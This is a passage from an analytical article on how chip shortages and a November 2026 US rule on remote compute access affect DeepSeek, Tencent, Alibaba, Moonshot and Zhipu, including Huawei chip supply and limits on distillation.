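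The training time for a competitive model presumably lies somewhere in between, and the lab could do nothing else with its chips during those months or years. So "could not train" probably means that DeepSeek couldn't train the model soon enough for it to be useful. That is still a serious handicap, because models soon become outdated.

The claim about money is weaker. The 50 billion yuan funding round works out to 1 million yuan, or about $148,000, for each of 50,000 GB300s, almost five times the price of an H100. Buyers outside China almost certainly pay far less than that for a GB300. But in mainland China in October, a Blackwell server, which usually holds eight chips, cost more than 20 million yuan. At that price, 50,000 chips would cost at least 125 billion yuan, two and a half times the funding round.

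The funding round could probably have bought the chips at foreign prices, though perhaps not the buildings, electricity and trial runs as well. It would have fallen far short at Chinese prices. Much of the shortage of money that Liang describes seems to result from the shortage of chips. The US controls are mainly responsible for that part of the money shortage, since Blackwell chips can't lawfully be sold to China.

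DeepSeek had plenty of money to run the chips it already owned. Kai-Fu Lee's 2025 estimate implies running costs of $600 to $800 million a year for 20,000 GPUs, which the $7.4 billion funding round would cover for nine to twelve years. Liang told the investors that he would ideally spend it all within half a year, because money is better turned into Nvidia cards than left in the bank. He said he would buy as many as he could get at a reasonable price.

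Liang could also have raised more. In *DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元*, 邹 (2026) cites an investor who told the Chinese magazine Caijing that the first round drew offers of over 100 billion yuan, twice what DeepSeek accepted. A second round had begun by mid-July. After the minutes leaked, DeepSeek told prospective backers that it would not sign in the coming days as planned. This was partly because Liang was frustrated by the reports of what he had said, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). By 5 August the round had resumed, and DeepSeek was seeking another 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion and hoped to sign later that month. Investors were still interested, even though Liang had told them that their money wouldn't buy the largest model.

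Lee had reached a similar conclusion about cost when he gave up 01.AI's largest models. Both he and Liang describe having limited chips, less capital than the Americans, and too few resources to reach the frontier. But Lee wanted a business that could support itself, and a smaller model was good enough for that. Liang's main goal is AGI, and he treats products for consumers and businesses as by-products, so the chip shortage that Lee could work around directly hinders Liang.

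### Huawei's chips as a way out

Few Nvidia chips reached China legally in the months around the meeting. Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July, according to 虎嗅's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). That is under $890 million, and Nvidia did not manage to sell all the chips it was licensed to sell.

Liang is surprisingly positive about Huawei. He says its 950 SuperPod, which joins many 950 chips into one machine, can fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance, at a somewhat higher price. But it takes four Huawei chips to do the work of one Nvidia chip, and they arrive two years later. He would write off Nvidia's chips over five years and Huawei's over three at most, because after that they would use too much electricity for the work they do. If the two companies' systems had the same price,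 this difference alone would make Huawei's at least two-thirds more expensive per year.

The four-to-one ratio matches his estimate of 200,000 Huawei chips or 50,000 Nvidia chips. *华为追赶英伟达* (梁, 2026) gives the ratio some support. It reports that Huawei's next-generation Ascend 960DT has twice the computing power of its predecessor, the 950, but still falls short of Nvidia's B300. A 950 must therefore have less than half the power of a B300. This rules out near parity between individual chips, though it doesn't establish the exact ratio.

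Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its 950 chips, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. That is 8% of the 200,000 Liang said he would need, and equivalent to 4,000 GB300s by his own ratio. Larger internet companies got more. In ChinaTalk's reading of the minutes, Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more than he did because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". The remark is unverified and doesn't specify which chips he meant or whose rules they broke. Liang said he was buying from Huawei to help it build the software and user community around its chips.

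Yao had called that software a bottleneck in January. Liang expects the industry to see within a year that it is no longer a problem, since AI can now write much of the code that ties a lab to CUDA. DeepSeek also uses TileLang, a higher-level language for programming different chips, and says this reduces performance by only 1 to 2%. 梁 reports that moving a commercial model to Ascend takes ten people at least six months. That is a burden for a start-up with little money but a minor expense for a lab with 50 billion yuan, so Liang is probably right about DeepSeek. The tools DeepSeek has since released for Ascend should make the move easier for others.

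By autumn, supply was the larger obstacle. Liang had expected the 950 SuperPod in the third or fourth quarter. After Huawei's September conference, Eric Xu told reporters that the training version was still in testing and would ship in quantity at the end of the year or early in 2027, according to 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路*. Xu expected many labs to train on it from then on, though the number would depend on how much Huawei could deliver. He urged Huawei's suppliers to "produce more".

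Huawei's plans suggest that Liang's figure of 200,000 chips was not an exaggeration. The company was deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips. Liao Heng, chief scientist of its chip division, told the same reporters that training the next generation of models would require clusters of roughly that size. He expected six or seven Chinese labs to be training such models within two years. If each needed 200,000 chips, they would need 1.2 to 1.4 million in total.

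Prices rose as buyers competed for limited supply. Huxiu (虎嗅) reports that the inference version of the 950 rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and that quotes for the training version rose 20 to 50% in two months, mainly because high-bandwidth memory had become more expensive. US restrictions on selling that memory to China probably contributed, as did a shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity. Huawei's Yu Chengdong said there was not enough capacity for both phones and AI chips.

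Even so, 200,000 chips at 80,000 yuan each would cost 16 billion yuan, about a third of DeepSeek's 50 billion yuan first funding round. The training version presumably costs more, but it would have to cost 250,000 yuan per chip to use up the whole round. DeepSeek could probably have paid for all the Huawei chips in Liang's estimate, but Huawei could supply no more than 8% of them.

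## What Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot said as supply tightened in November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese labs that could not get enough chips at home could rent them abroad. A lab in Beijing could train a model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without bringing any chips into China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover computing capacity sold over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

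*Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate by Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research that overseas data centres supplied about 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected this overseas supply to grow from the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

### The rule of 19 November

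The new rule took effect on 19 November, three days after the US government filed it. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the existing restrictions.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 750 H100s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The modest cluster DeepSeek used to train V3 would have been almost three times the limit.

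Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the US.

Businesses reacted within days. Kok and colleagues report that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in South-East Asia, and that bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. The price of renting a B300 was $7.72 an hour at the end of October and then fell 7%, according to an index cited by The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One would expect a fall if Chinese customers were leaving the market.

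### Tencent on 18 November

On Tencent's quarterly earnings call on 18 November, the first analyst question was about the rule. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the next version of Hunyuan, its main model family, would now take longer to train. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It sets everyone back in China." Lau added that everyone had less advanced compute to work with, no matter when they had started leasing or building capacity abroad, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

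Lau did not say how long the delay would be, but its length should soon be clear. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on the call, lists a major Hunyuan release about every two months since late April, most recently on 4 November. Investors had expected the next one around the turn of the year.

James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said he saw no effect on the company's cloud business, which mainly runs inference. He said Tencent could do that work on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips.

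Tencent does not appear to have been short of money. Its capital spending in the quarter was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times the figure a year earlier. It also paid about 86 billion yuan in advance, mostly for computing power, which took its free cash flow from plus 16.9 billion to minus 69.1 billion. These prepayments were well over the 50 billion that DeepSeek raised in its first funding round. They turned Tencent's net cash of 58.2 billion yuan at the end of June into net debt of 13.7 billion at the end of September, but it also held shares in listed companies worth 505 billion. Mitchell said Tencent was now leaving some of the prepaid contracts because of the recent changes.

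Part of the delay may still be Tencent's choice. Pony Ma, the chief executive, said on the same call that the company was giving more compute to customers who rent GPUs or pay to use models. GPU rental revenue had grown by more than 30% in one quarter. Three months earlier, managers had said they would not resell computing power, even though doing so could have earned a profit of over 30%. Some of the rented chips may be unsuitable for training a large model, and Mitchell said that each chip could now produce far more text than before, which frees capacity. But Tencent was renting out GPUs while its own model was late, so it had at least some control over the length of the delay.

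### Alibaba on 19 November

By contrast, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on an earnings call the next day that the rule would affect next year's products and services, and that cloud growth could slow to between 30% and 45%. He thought it was too early to say what would happen to the Qwen models.

Alibaba's quarterly cloud revenue had just grown 53% from a year earlier, to 61 billion yuan. The slower growth target of 30 to 45% applies to the financial year that starts in April 2027, and Wu expected growth above 50% to return in the second half of 2028, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*. Yicai Global describes the target as unchanged, while the Chinese business magazine Caixin reports that Alibaba lowered its expectations. Starting from 61 billion yuan, quarterly revenue a year later would be about 3 to 12 billion yuan lower with 30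 to 45% growth than with 50%.

Caixin also reports that Alibaba may reduce its goal of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032. Wu kept the target of $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030.

The two companies may have given different warnings because they allocate scarce chips differently. Wu said the best chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, would go first to developing Alibaba's own models and to a few close partners. Ordinary cloud customers would have to wait, which would slow cloud growth. In January, Lin Junyang complained that serving customers used up most of the Qwen team's compute, so Alibaba seems to have changed its priorities.

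Wu was very confident about T-Head. Ganglani quotes him as saying its current chips can "fully" support the training of very large models, but Yicai Global reports that he expected this by the first quarter of 2027. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which gives him a reason to praise it. He also said Alibaba was already training the next generation of Qwen on its own chips, so outsiders will be able to judge the result.

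Alibaba can afford chips too, although the spending has hurt its finances. BNN Bloomberg's *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026) reports the drop in profit for the previous quarter. In the September quarter, the company had a net cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan.

### What the companies had told investors since 2023

Tencent had spent years assuring investors that it had enough chips. On its earnings call of 15 November 2023, a month after the US announced a ban on H800 sales to China, Lau said the company had one of the country's largest stocks of AI chips, with enough H800s for at least a couple more generations of Hunyuan. But he expected the ban to make it harder for Tencent to rent chips to cloud customers.

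On 14 May 2025, after the United States halted sales of the H20, Lau again said that the stockpile would last for a few more generations. He added that Tencent was getting good results from smaller training clusters and could use better software to get more from each chip.

Tencent's message began to change on 13 November 2025, when it said that its capital spending for the year would fall short of its earlier guidance because of the supply of AI chips, though it still had enough chips for its own use. A year later, Lau told investors that the next model would take longer. In 2023 he had thought that Tencent's cloud business was at risk and its models were safe, but by 2026 the company was saying that the risk was to its models and that the cloud business was safe.

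Lau's earlier assurances may have been true. Tencent kept releasing models, but a stock of chips large enough for one generation of models may be too small for a much larger generation. By 2026 the company also relied on computing capacity outside China, which a stockpile at home could not fully replace.

Alibaba acknowledged harm from the controls much earlier. On 16 November 2023 it cancelled plans to make its cloud division a separate company, saying the expanded US controls had made the division's prospects uncertain. It later became more optimistic, and in February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That November, a year before the new rule and while Alibaba was still growing fast, Wu told investors that the company could not add servers fast enough to keep up with orders.

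Statements like these are easier to check than Liang's remark in his 2024 interview. Regulators can punish a listed company for misleading its shareholders, and its next accounts may expose a false claim. Executives also have reason not to exaggerate bad news, because admitting that a product will be late can lower the share price. Liang, however, had no shareholders to reassure.

On the other hand, the new US rule gave Tencent a convenient excuse for weak results, since its revenue had just missed analysts' forecasts and its adjusted operating profit had fallen 6%. Both calls also took place within three days of the rule's release, so Lau and Wu could only predict its effects.

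### Moonshot, Zhipu and the limits on distillation

The most specific forecast of delay came from unnamed sources familiar with the matter, cited in a Reuters report that The Business Times published on 26 November. They said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. KIberblick calculates that the next model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around the middle of 2027. It also cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

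The forecast is plausible for a lab that rents much of its compute abroad. The estimated average loss for Chinese firms is 30% of their compute. If each model takes a fixed amount of computing, a lab that loses that much needs about 1.4 times as long, so a six-month wait becomes eight to nine months. The lab would have to lose half its compute for the time to double. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot are the most vulnerable because they would have to rent from their rivals. Tencent and Alibaba own data centres in China.

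Reuters also reported that Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation, so the new rule cannot explain every delay. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been making this harder to do with their models. Zhipu then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

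The rule therefore did not cause Zhipu's delay, though it may cause the next one. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg broadcast, wrongly attributes Zhipu's delay to the latest restrictions.

The two problems probably make each other worse. A lab that can no longer use a stronger model's answers needs more experiments and expert labelling, so it needs more compute just as compute becomes harder to rent. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes pressure from both the US government and American labs. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, and lists the distillation crackdown alongside the export controls.

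### Whether the rule will speed up China's chip industry

Lau also predicted that the US controls would "speed up" the development of Chinese chips by forcing every Chinese company to rely on them. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports that he accepted the controls would slow AI down first. Wu expected T-Head to increase production in 2027 or 2028 and to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027.

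The rule gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips, but China's chipmakers already had more orders than they could fill. Ho said that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was running at 98% of capacity, and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. With that wait, a lab that ordered in November 2026 would get its chips in late 2027 at the earliest. Most of the first training versions of Huawei's 950, due around the start of 2027, will presumably go to customers who ordered before the rule.

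A researcher cited by EconoTimes estimated that Chinese-made chips provide about a third of the AI computing capacity inside China, though the figure is uncertain because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in. If 30% of Chinese companies' capacity is abroad, Chinese-made chips provide only about 23% of the total. The capacity they provide would have to more than double just to replace what the companies rent overseas.

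Analysts also doubt that Chinese chips are good enough to train the best models. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research said the chips could handle some inference, but that frontier training needs the most advanced processors. Sun said the gap with American companies could widen over the next two years as they install newer Nvidia chips. Sun thought DeepSeek might cope better than other start-ups because it had already used Huawei chips for some of its training.

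More orders could still help Chinese chipmakers raise money and improve their software, but to make many more chips they need more factory capacity and high-bandwidth memory. The US government is considering further limits on sales of chipmaking equipment and AI memory to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026). Those limits could delay the growth in supply that Lau and Wu are counting on.
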